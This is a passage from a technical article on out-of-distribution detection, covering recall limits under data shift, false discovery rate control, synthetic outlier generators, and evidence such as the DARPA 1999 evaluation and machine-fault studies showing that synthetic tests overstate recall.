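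Balachandran proves that this has an unavoidable cost, because changed normal inputs and real outliers can look identical without labels. In the one-day example, suppose the outliers' scores are distributed exactly like the top 1% of normal scores. Then 1,099 images score above the threshold, 999 of them normal and 100 of them outliers. The same 1,099 high scores could appear on a day with no outliers, if a change in normal images had pushed the false-positive rate to 1.099%. A method that guarantees a 1% rate could flag only 1,000 of them on that day. Since it can't tell the two days apart, it also flags 1,000 on the day with outliers, and catches at most 91% of them on average. In general, for a target rate α and a base rate π, the limit on recall is

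α / (π + α(1 − π)).

If 5% of inputs were outliers, it would be 17%. This is a worst case, and outliers that score far above normal inputs are easier to separate.

Balachandran's own method estimates an upper limit on the share of outliers in recent traffic and adjusts the threshold to allow for them. It met the 10% target in all 1,695 tests where the normal data had changed, with an average false-positive rate of 4.2%. In the median test, its recall was 67% of what an ideally placed threshold would have achieved.

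Letting the detector itself learn from unlabelled traffic is riskier. Some detectors store the inputs they score as most unusual and use them as examples of outliers. Balachandran found that when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were normal inputs, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.163. Human labels can help. *ASAT* (2025) uses them to adjust the score and the threshold during use. It guarantees a limit on one of the error rates, but the guarantee assumes that the outliers keep coming from the same population.

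### Harmless but unfamiliar inputs

Images from a new scanner count as outliers even if the classifier reads them correctly, so flagging them isn't a false positive. But they take a reviewer just as long to check, and the number of alarms they will cause can't be predicted from old calibration data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor with its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, and it flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. If 1% of the company's images were harmless but flagged at that same rate, they would add 984 alarms a day, nearly doubling the total.

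Two studies from 2022 tested image detectors for this problem. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily mistake familiar objects in a new style for OOD inputs. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much harmless variation reduced performance. They treated one class of CIFAR-10 photos as normal and the other nine as outliers, and used a nearest-neighbour score on the features of a pretrained network. They then added altered copies of the normal test images, which still counted as normal. Some copies were rotated, flipped, cropped or recoloured, and others had one of 19 corruptions, such as blur, noise or fog, at five levels of severity. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the ten choices of normal class:

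| Network | Original images | With rotations, crops, etc. | With corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 90.2% | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| ResNet152 | 89.5% | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.9% | 80.2% | 84.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.3% | 93.9% | 92.6% |

Khazaie and colleagues also tested four published detectors with aeroplanes as the normal class, adding copies rotated by 90 degrees. AUROC fell by between 4.6 and 37.7 percentage points. CSI had the largest drop, from 89.8% to 52.1%. It learns partly by treating transformed normal images as outliers, so it can be expected to score a rotated aeroplane as unusual. A simple fix, scaling each feature vector to length 1, raised ResNet152's result on the rotated and cropped images from 68.4% to 90.9%.

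These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks are old and an AUROC doesn't measure how many altered images a detector would flag at a 1% false-positive rate. Whether an alteration is harmless also depends on the application, since a hospital may well want an alarm for a chest X-ray turned on its side.

Shift detectors can still respond strongly to changes that do little harm to accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital or bank records. On four datasets, moving to a new population reduced accuracy by less than about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. All five standard shift detectors separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

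Badea and colleagues tested on chest X-rays whether the size of a monitoring signal predicted how much a classifier deteriorated. When they measured deterioration by errors in the classifier's probabilities, three signals based on its outputs beat a baseline that always predicted the average deterioration, but neither signal based on its internal features did. One of the feature signals was the best predictor of losses in AUROC, so which signals were useful depended on how they measured deterioration.

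### Controlling the share of alarms that are false

A team may care more about the share of its alarms that are false than about the share of normal inputs it flags. The share of alarms that are false is the false discovery proportion, which equals one minus precision. In the one-day example, this proportion is 91% even at 95% recall. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over many batches of inputs.

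The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR below a chosen level α. A team collects a batch of m inputs, computes a conformal p-value for each, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With ten inputs and a 10% target, the limits αk/m are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028, and the rest are above 0.1. The second is above its limit of 0.02, but the third is below its limit of 0.03, so the team flags all three inputs.

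The limits work because normal inputs rarely have very small p-values. Among m normal inputs, about αk would have a p-value below αk/m by chance, which is a fraction α of the k inputs flagged. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid for conformal p-values that share a calibration set.

Unlike a fixed false-positive rate, this procedure makes the decision on one input depend on the others in its batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, simulated a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and 2,500 calibration inputs. The procedure flagged a lone outlier 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25, but an outlier with the same score and p-value only 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine of the normal inputs in the larger batch with outliers raised that rate to 69.9%.

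The procedure also needs far more calibration data when outliers are rare. To flag 100 of the company's 100,000 images at a 10% FDR, it needs 100 p-values of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With only 1,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure can't flag any images unless it flags at least 1,000 at once. Even if all 100 outliers scored above every calibration image, only about 100 normal images would too, by chance, so the company would almost never get an alarm. Splitting the day into smaller batches with the same share of outliers wouldn't help.

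More calibration data won't make up for a detector's poor recall at very low false-positive rates. Hennhöfer and Preisach ran three detectors on eight datasets, using batches of 100 inputs, five of them outliers, and a 10% FDR target. With 100 calibration inputs, no detector's average recall exceeded 4.3%. With 2,000, it was still below 15% for 17 of the 24 combinations, and doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 had changed recall by at most 3.3 percentage points. Recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate predicted which combinations did well (rank correlation 0.92) much better than AUROC did (0.43). On one dataset, a detector with an AUROC of 0.970 caught 4.2% of outliers, while on another, a detector with an AUROC of 0.867 caught 33.5%.

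Changes in normal data can also push the false discovery rate (FDR) above its target. In tests with a strong shift, the median FDR reached about 25% against a target of 10%. Giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new data can bring the FDR back under control, but it lowers recall, the share of outliers detected. In a milder shift with 2,000 calibration inputs, median recall fell from 9.9% without weighting to 8.1% with exact weights and 5.2% with estimated weights.

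Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) points out that the share of alarms that are false can be much higher in a single batch. A team also loses the guarantee if it raises the target after seeing too few alarms. The paper derives upper bounds on the false share that hold for every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so a team can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

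FDR control doesn't limit missed outliers, since a procedure that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. Controlling FDR does make the number of alarms more sensitive to recall. At 90% precision, the company would get about 106 alarms a day if it caught 95 outliers and about 41 if it caught 37. But a drop to 41 alarms could also mean that only 39 outliers arrived that day and the company caught 95% of them.

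## How synthetic outliers are made and why they can be too easy to detect

A team can't determine recall from calibration or the number of alarms, so it has to estimate recall by running the detector on known outliers. Real outliers are rare and often unlabelled, so teams commonly make synthetic ones. The X-ray company measured 95% recall on synthetic outliers but 37% on real ones. The simple calculation below produces both figures by assuming that the synthetic outliers' only fault is that they are too unusual.

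### The main generators

The simplest generator picks random points. For a table of measurements, it draws each feature uniformly between a minimum and a maximum. For images, it draws each pixel this way, which produces something like television static. Random points don't preserve any relations between features, so in data with many features they are very unusual. If normal data fill half the range of each of 20 independent features, a random point falls inside the normal range on all 20 about once in a million draws. With two features, it does so a quarter of the time. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), which trains detectors on uniform random points, acknowledges that these points don't represent unknown anomalies and that its model generally does worse on unknown anomalies than on the random points.

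One way to make synthetic outliers is to corrupt real inputs. In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2023) did this to medical images using two methods. In the first, they applied a heavy mix of distortions, cut the image into 16 squares and shuffled them. In the second, they passed the image through a random filter wide enough to destroy most of the detail. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each square but breaks up the anatomy and leaves visible seams. Milder corruptions, such as blur, noise or rotation, change only one property. Adding grain to an ordinary X-ray, for example, imitates one feature of a new scanner, but the contrast, resolution and patients are still those of the old one.

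Pasted patches are common in factory inspection, where real defects are small. The generator cuts a piece from one part of a product photo and pastes it elsewhere, or fills an irregular blob with a foreign texture. Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, often determines the blob's shape. Only the patch and its edges differ from the original photo. A pasted texture usually doesn't reproduce the way a real dent changes the light around it or a real scratch follows the material.

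Some generators create outliers among the features inside a neural network instead of creating inputs. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls these "virtual outliers". Like the Mahalanobis score, it treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. It draws 10,000 random points from the cloud and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. This point lies at the edge of a known class, and nobody can look at it because it corresponds to no image.

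Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that synthetic outliers lack variety when they all lie near the edges of classes. Their method starts halfway between two classes and takes a series of steps that favour points far from both. The outliers it collects along the way range from slightly to very unusual.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can turn points in feature space into images. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called Dream-OOD. A classifier first learns to place each image near the numerical code that the diffusion model uses for its class name. The method then picks a training image at the edge of its class, makes several copies of its features with random noise added, and keeps the copy farthest from the training data. The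 diffusion model generates a picture from this copy instead of from the usual code for a text prompt. The picture has strange content, and it also has whatever look the diffusion model gives all its pictures.

Language models can write outliers for text classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had them write stand-ins for unfamiliar text, which they used with classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic language and sorting reviews into positive and negative. Developers ask for text that differs from the normal data in topic or style, but the result may also have an unrequested difference in wording, which may be more even and more grammatical than what people type.

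### Pixel space and feature space

Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared outliers made from pixels with outliers made from features. They trained detectors on ten collections of medical images, including skin lesions, blood cells and colon tissue, and tested them on two kinds of real outlier. One kind came from a different type of image altogether, such as skin photos shown to a classifier of blood cells. The other showed diseases or tissue types that they had left out of training. Averaging their results over the ten collections gives these AUROCs:

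| Synthetic examples used in training | Different type of image | New disease or tissue type |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in feature space (VOS) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Outliers in pixel space (an earlier method, NDA) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Outliers in pixel space, plus extra normal examples in feature space | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Pixel-space outliers greatly improved detection of unrelated images but barely improved detection of new diseases. This is probably because a badly damaged image, like an unrelated one, differs from normal images all over, while a new disease may change only a small region. Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute the weakness of the feature-space outliers to their limited variety. The third method's gain on new diseases came with its extra normal examples, which it drew from the tails of each class. VOS draws its outliers from those same tails, so the two methods give similar points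 opposite labels.

The choice of space matters even more when the outliers serve as a test. Feature-space outliers enter the network near its last layer, so they can't show whether the earlier layers would produce unusual features for an unusual image. They can also make a test circular. Suppose a team scored VOS outliers with the Mahalanobis distance, and normal features formed well-separated Gaussian clusters. Each outlier would be the most distant of 10,000 draws, so almost all of them would exceed a threshold that only 1% of normal inputs exceed. Recall would be close to 100% even if the team had never tested a real outlier.

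### Training, tuning and testing

Synthetic outliers can be useful in training without being realistic, as long as they push the detector towards a boundary that works on real outliers. A separate test can check whether they do. Du and colleagues trained an object detector, a model that finds and names things in a photo, with several kinds of artificial outlier and tested it on real photos of unfamiliar objects. Training with random noise in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a standard score without any outlier training, 0.89 for VOS and 0.90 for training on real outlier photos. Blends of two normal images look more like photographs than noise does, but training with them lowered the AUROC to between 0.61 and 0.64.

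*Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes the same point about networks of accounts or transactions. Its five kinds of synthetic anomaly lie in different regions of feature space from the real ones. According to the paper, they are meant to make the model sensitive to disturbances in general, not to imitate real anomalies.

Tuning is more demanding, because the option that does best on synthetic outliers must also do best on real ones. This applies when a team uses synthetic outliers to choose between detectors, network layers or values of k for the nearest-neighbour score. If the best option is the same for both, the recall figures can all be too high without affecting the choice. Narayanaswamy and colleagues avoided this requirement by choosing their settings for classification accuracy on normal images, which requires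 no outliers.

A final test has the strictest requirements for synthetic outliers because the recall figure itself must be right. Evidence that a generator is good for training doesn't show that its outliers meet those requirements. In both of their papers, Du and colleagues used synthetic outliers only in training and measured the results on existing photo collections.

### Recall as a sum over kinds of outlier

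Overall recall is an average over the kinds of outlier that arrive. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the real outliers and the detector catches a fraction r_k of them, then

recall = Σ w_k r_k.

A synthetic test has its own shares v_k and its own recalls s_k, so it measures Σ v_k s_k. The error splits into two parts:

Σ v_k s_k − Σ w_k r_k = Σ (v_k − w_k) s_k + Σ w_k (s_k − r_k).

The first part comes from testing on the wrong mix of kinds, and the second from synthetic examples that are easier or harder than real outliers of the same kind. Here is a made-up example for the X-ray company:

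| Kind of outlier | Share of real outliers | Share of test | Recall on real ones | Recall on synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb X-rays | 10% | 40% | 99% | 99% |
| Side-on chest X-rays | 20% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Images from a new scanner | 70% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The test gives a recall of 88%, but the true figure is 40%. Of the 48-point error, 18 points come from the test's mix of outlier types. Limb X-rays make up most of the test because they are easy to obtain, and they are also easy to detect, while most real outliers come from the new scanner. The other 30 points come mainly from synthetic scanner images that are too easy to detect. If the company knew the real share of each outlier type, it could reweight the test results and get 70%, which would remove the 18-point error but leave the 30-point one.

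Reweighting can't correct for a kind of outlier that is missing from the test. If the company had tested only limb and side-on X-rays in equal numbers, it would have measured 94.5% and had no figure for 70% of its outliers. Missing kinds are likely to be hard to detect, because people make the outliers they can think of, which tend to look obviously wrong.

The mix of outliers can also decide which of two detectors looks better. Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD with NPOS, an earlier method that trains on feature-space outliers, using ImageNet-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, as normal data. At a 5% false-positive rate, Dream-OOD caught 76% of nature photos from the iNaturalist collection and 46% of close-up photos of textures, while NPOS caught 46% of the nature photos and 91% of the textures. In a test made up of these two kinds, NPOS catches more outliers overall if textures are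 more than about 40% of them. A team that tuned its system on artificial textures would pick NPOS, which would be the worse choice if most of the team's real outliers were unfamiliar plants and animals.

### Exaggerated severity

Even with the right kinds in the right shares, outliers can be too extreme. Suppose normal inputs have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Suppose outlier scores have the same spread around a higher average. Recall is then the area of the outlier curve above 2.33:

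| Average outlier score | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

If the synthetic outliers have an average score of 4 and the real ones average 2, recall is 95% in the test but 37% on real outliers. AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.92, which many people would still call a good result. An outlier with a score of 2 scores higher than most normal inputs, which is enough for a high AUROC, but it is still below the detection threshold.

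Making corruptions more severe removes doubt about the labels, because a slightly blurred X-ray might still count as normal but a ruined one would not. Narayanaswamy and colleagues deliberately used severe corruptions, which is reasonable for training. In a test, the same settings would put most outliers far above the threshold, so good and mediocre detectors would look about the same. If the outliers' scores averaged 5, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be 99.6%, and a detector that shifted the scores by only 4 would look almost as good.

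### Traces of the generator

Synthetic outliers can also differ from normal inputs in ways unrelated to being out of distribution. For example, the hospital's archive might store normal X-rays as compressed files, while the generator saves its output uncompressed. Every outlier in the test then lacks the faint blocky pattern that compression leaves. A detector that flags images without this pattern will catch all of them, but it will catch real outliers only if they are also uncompressed. The edges of pasted patches, the smoothness of some generated images and the stock phrases of a language model can make synthetic outliers easy to detect in the same way.

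Traces of the generation process can also make synthetic outliers harder to detect. Text from a language model tends to be predictable to other language models, so a detector that uses perplexity may give it a low outlier score, and recall could be lower than on odd text written by people.

A detector is most likely to learn these traces when the same generator supplies both its training and test outliers. A classifier trained to separate normal inputs from a generator's output learns to estimate how many times more likely each input is to come from the generator than from the normal population. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios gives the highest possible recall on that generator's outliers for any chosen false-positive rate. With enough training data, the test therefore measures the best recall that *any* detector could reach on those outliers. Testing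 on fresh samples shows that the detector hasn't memorized individual examples, but those samples carry the same traces and differ from normal data in the same way.

The direction of the difference matters as well as its size. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) examined photos of reusable factory containers. For one class of container, the average change in features caused by synthetic defects pointed 73° away from the average change caused by real ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, a hypothetical detector that measures change only along the synthetic direction would catch 95% of synthetic defects that move the features by four standard deviations. It would catch only 12% of real defects of the same size, because they would raise its score by 4 × cos 73°, or about 1.2 standard deviations. These recall figures are illustrative,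 because actual classifiers use more than one direction.

### Choosing the detector on the test set

Teams often try many versions of a detector and report the one with the highest recall. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 60%, and a team tests each on its own sample of 50 outliers. The measured recalls will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the highest will average about 73%. With 5,000 outliers per sample, the highest would average only about 61%. The effect is smaller if the versions share one sample, as they usually do, because their errors are correlated. Synthetic outliers are easy to generate, so a team can largely remove this source of error by using more of them.

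A second problem is that some versions of the detector may respond to traces left by the generator. Those versions will score best on a synthetic test of any size, so the team will select them. They will also score well on a separate set of synthetic outliers from the same generator, so testing on that set won't reveal the problem.

### The DARPA 1999 evaluation

All of this happened in a large public test of software that detects network attacks. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the test in 1999 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real network traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory simulated an air force base's network. It gave eight organizations three weeks of traffic for developing their systems, then tested the systems on two more weeks containing 201 attacks. The best four systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed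 to find, with no more than 100 false alarms, or ten a day.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, suspected that some detections depended on quirks of the simulation. To test this, they wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of each packet that opened a connection to the network, and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that was absent from the training data. The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address. It detected 79 of the 177 attacks that left evidence in the traffic they used (45%), with 43 false alarms, which would have put it among the leading systems.

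When they then added an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server to both the training and test data, the same detector found none of the attacks.

The main fault was that the simulated normal traffic varied too little. In the attack-free weeks, only 29 different outside addresses opened connections to the simulated network. The university server had 24,924, and 45% of them appeared just once. An attack from a new address therefore stood out in the simulation, while on a real public web server new addresses arrive all the time. The field that limits how many routers a packet can pass through had 9 different values in the simulation and 177 in the real traffic. Some attacks had an unusual value in this field, which Mahoney and Chan attributed to the laboratory using different machines to produce attacks and background traffic.

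Mahoney and Chan also tested serious detectors, including four of their own. The table shows how many of the 177 attacks each detector found at 100 false alarms. The figures in brackets count only detections that made sense given how the attack worked, which Mahoney and Chan judged by rules they admit are somewhat subjective.

| Detector | Simulated traffic only | Real traffic mixed in |
|---|---|---|
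| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

Across the four detectors, implausible detections fell from 156 to 25. Plausible ones also fell, from 157 to 81, so the artefacts can't account for the whole decline. Real traffic contains more harmless oddities, so a detector has to become less sensitive to stay within 100 false alarms. LERAD learns rules about normal traffic and drops those that raise false alarms on a validation sample. It dropped 10% to 20% of its rules on simulated traffic and about half on the mixture.

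The exact numbers may be unreliable because Mahoney and Chan had real traffic from only one server, and it already contained some attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests. A detector that learned to treat these as normal could have missed similar attacks in the test, which would exaggerate the fall.

An OOD test usually has the opposite arrangement, with real normal inputs and synthetic outliers. It is open to the same error, because a detector can use any consistent difference in how the two sets were produced as a clue. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) cites the DARPA case among its reasons for distrusting synthetic benchmarks. It recommends that normal and anomalous examples come from different real processes, so that the anomalies aren't just extreme members of the normal population. VOS outliers fail this requirement by design,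 as do random points and most corruptions. The paper also recommends that benchmarks control how closely the anomalies resemble normal data, so that an easy test isn't mistaken for a hard one.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers have known a version of this problem, called spectrum bias, for decades. One way to evaluate a diagnostic test is to try it on people who definitely have the disease and on healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the two groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe disease is easier to detect, which raises the measured sensitivity. Healthy volunteers have few of the other conditions that can trigger a false positive, which raises the measured specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears). The test does worse in a clinic, where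 doctors use it on people with early or ambiguous symptoms.

Pavlou and colleagues cite an estimate of its size by Lijmer and colleagues, who reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests. Studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated performance, with diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it.

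Tripling an odds ratio at a fixed false-positive rate raises recall by less than a factor of three. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and a true recall of 37%, the odds that it flags an outlier are 0.37 to 0.63, or 0.59. Tripling those odds gives 1.76, or a recall of 64%. The severity example above is far more extreme, since going from 37% to 95% multiplies the odds by more than 30. Later reviews of medical studies found that the size of the bias differs greatly between diagnostic tests, so the factor of three can't be used to correct results for OOD detectors. It does show that the choice of cases can change a result substantially even when every case is a real patient.

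Healthy controls also have a counterpart in unusually uniform normal data. Suppose a team tests its detector on a research collection of normal X-rays whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 1 for ordinary X-rays. A threshold of 1.86 flags 1% of the collection. Recall on the real outliers from the severity example, whose scores average 2, rises from 37% to 56%. But in use, the detector will flag 3.1% of ordinary X-rays, about three times the target, and the extra recall comes entirely from this higher false-positive rate.

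Cases and controls can be collected separately without causing the bias. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, studied 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom had one. They repeatedly combined all 289 with a random sample of the others, from one to four per case. After they corrected for the sampling, their estimates of accuracy were on average almost identical to those from the full group. The estimates matched because everyone in the samples came from the population in which doctors would use the test. An OOD test can likewise contain a much higher proportion of outliers than real traffic and still give the right recall, as long as its outliers are representative of real ones. Synthetic outliers aren't sampled from any real population, so a team has to establish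 separately that they behave like real outliers.

### When synthetic outliers are too hard, or aren't outliers

Some generators can also label normal points as outliers. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) point out in *phepy* that random points can land among normal data, since nothing in the method stops them. If every possible input is normal, a generator will still produce "outliers", all of them mislabelled. Adversarial generators, which change an input slightly in the direction that most increases a model's error, can also produce points that overlap with normal data.

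Rotation causes a similar problem. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) used rotated photos from CIFAR-10 as training outliers. Performance was weaker for aeroplanes and cars, which the paper attributes to rotated copies that looked too much like normal photos. The problem disappeared when the outliers came from a different photo collection. *Bad-OOD* reports that outlier images generated by diffusion models are often either so close to the normal data that their status is ambiguous or so far away that they look unrealistic. *Synthesis4AD* (2026) describes the same split among methods for making defects in three-dimensional scans, where some produced defects that drifted towards normal objects and others produced defects that formed separate clusters.

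In a test, mislabelled outliers lower the measured recall. If a fraction c of the supposed outliers are really normal, the detector flags them at its false-positive rate f, and the test measures

(1 − c)r + cf,

where r is the recall on the rest. With c = 20%, r = 80% and f = 1%, the measured recall is 64%. The detector is right to ignore most of the mislabelled inputs, but the test counts them as misses. A team that responded by lowering the threshold would get more false alarms for nothing.

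There are ways to reduce the overlap during training. Li and Zhang's method rejects a new point if it is much more typical of a known class than the halfway point where the search began. Krumbiegel and colleagues keep the doubtful points but give each one a weight of

1 − f_ID / max(f_ID, f_OOD),

where f_ID and f_OOD are the densities of normal data and synthetic outliers at that point. If the densities are 0.3 and 0.4, the weight is 0.25. Wherever normal data are at least as dense as the synthetic outliers, it is zero. Applying either rule to a test set would remove many wrong labels, but it would also remove real outliers' closest imitations, and so make the test easier.

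Catching hard synthetic outliers shows that a detector will catch real ones only if the real ones differ from normal data in the same way and by at least as much. A detector could learn to spot tiny adversarial changes to pixels and still miss a new scanner's smooth change in contrast. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* adds that no generator can reliably produce the worst case when an attacker designs inputs specifically to get past the detector.

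## What happened when the same detectors met synthetic and real outliers

A synthetic test can overstate recall for any of the reasons above. To measure by how much, researchers have to run the same detector on both synthetic and real outliers, which they can do only where someone has already collected real ones.

The experiments test whether a detector's score on synthetic outliers predicts its score on real ones and, separately, whether training on synthetic outliers helps a detector catch real ones.

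### Faults in five types of machine

In *MIMII-Agent*, Purohit, Nishida and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real faults in bearings, gearboxes, fans, valves and slide rails. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it only on recordings of normal machines, so it should rebuild unfamiliar sounds less accurately. The size of the error is the OOD score. For each machine type, they had 900 ten-second clips of normal sound, 50 of real faults and 50 of synthetic faults.

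To make a synthetic fault, they started with a computer-generated clip of normal machine sound. A GPT-4 model received a short description of the machine and chose one of ten effects to add, such as squeaking, rattling or hissing. They also tried choosing the effects by keyword rules (bearings squeak, for example) and at random. The table gives the AUROC for each set of faults:

| Machine | Real faults | Effects chosen by GPT-4 | Effects chosen by keyword | Effects chosen at random |
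|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gearboxes | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bearings | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Slide rails | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Valves | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The detector was little better than chance on real bearing faults, but a team that tested it only on the synthetic faults from GPT-4 would have thought it fairly good. The paper doesn't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If the scores followed the bell curves in the severity example, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be about 19% on the synthetic bearing faults and 2% on the real ones.

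The gap between synthetic and real scores also varied too much for a simple correction. With the GPT-4 faults, it was 0.02 for fans and between 0.25 and 0.28 for the other four machines. With keyword rules, synthetic fan faults were harder to detect than real ones, so a synthetic score isn't a reliable upper limit.

The order of the machines from easiest to hardest was much more stable. It was the same for real faults, GPT-4 faults and keyword faults, but random effects changed it, moving valves from hardest to easiest. Purohit and colleagues recommend synthetic faults only for this kind of ranking, which they call relative evaluation. It would show maintenance engineers where they can rely on the detector and where they should inspect more often. Purohit and colleagues expect more severe test faults to raise AUROC without changing the order of the machines. That is plausible if the synthetic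 faults exaggerate severity by a similar amount for every machine. Random effects probably don't, because a hiss that stands out against one machine may be masked by the normal noise of another.

Five machines can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance. But the order of bearings, slide rails and valves is uncertain. Their AUROCs are only 0.02 apart, and with 50 real faults per machine, an AUROC near 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.04. Another 50 recordings of each could easily rearrange them. The match does show that the tests on synthetic faults correctly identified fans as the easy case, but it can't show how often the method would misplace a sixth type of machine.

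The synthetic clips also began as generated sound, whereas the normal clips were recordings, and some of the inflation could come from that difference. Scoring generated clips without any effect would have measured how much, but the paper reports no such control. The difference can't explain all of the inflation, because the keyword faults, which presumably started from the same kind of clip, had much lower scores than the GPT-4 faults.

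### Near-perfect scores in validation

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports a similar gap for a classifier trained on one or more known kinds of outlier as well as random points. The tests covered network traffic, two sets of patient records, photos of factory products and harmful text, and mainly used kinds of outlier absent from training.

The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is 1 for a perfect detector. AUPR depends on the share of outliers in the test, and a detector that scores inputs at random gets an AUPR roughly equal to that share. On validation data made up of normal examples, known outliers and random points, the AUPR was always high and usually perfect. On unknown outliers it could be low, and most of the models did poorly on harmful text. In the network data, the AUPR was 0.79 for denial-of-service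 attacks (0.43 by chance) and 0.65 for probes that scan a network for weaknesses (0.20 by chance). Like AUROC, AUPR doesn't give recall at a chosen false-positive rate.

Many teams stop training a network when its performance on validation data stops improving, which is called early stopping. The researchers based this decision on the validation loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce. They didn't use validation AUPR because a good score on the random points didn't imply a good score on unknown outliers. The loss can also keep falling after the AUPR has reached 1 and can no longer separate a good version of the network from a better one. But the loss still depends partly on the random points, so it can't replace a test on real outliers.

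### Choosing between detectors

A team may want synthetic outliers only to choose the better of two detectors. The ranking of machines doesn't show whether this works, because it compares one detector across machines. Purohit and colleagues provide a small test, since they scored every clip by both reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over the five machines, reconstruction error had the higher AUROC on GPT-4 faults (0.85 against 0.83), but Mahalanobis distance did better on real ones (0.66 against 0.63). The better detector also differed between synthetic and real faults for bearings, gearboxes and slide rails. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a team that relied on the synthetic faults would have picked the detector that did slightly worse on real ones.

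An older study looked at this choice on a larger scale. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, used a nearest-neighbour score with ten pretrained image networks and tried to pick the best network for each of 329 tasks. In 302 of the tasks, one species of bird or flower was normal and the other species were outliers. In the other 27, the outliers were defects in factory products. The synthetic outliers came from a diffusion model that blended pairs of normal images. The table shows how well the chosen networks did on real outliers:

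| Real outliers | Best network picked | AUROC of the network picked | AUROC of the largest network | AUROC of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other birds | 109 of 200 tasks | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Other flowers | 62 of 102 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Product defects (MVTec-AD) | 2 of 15 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.757 |
| Product defects (VisA) | 0 of 12 | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.824 |

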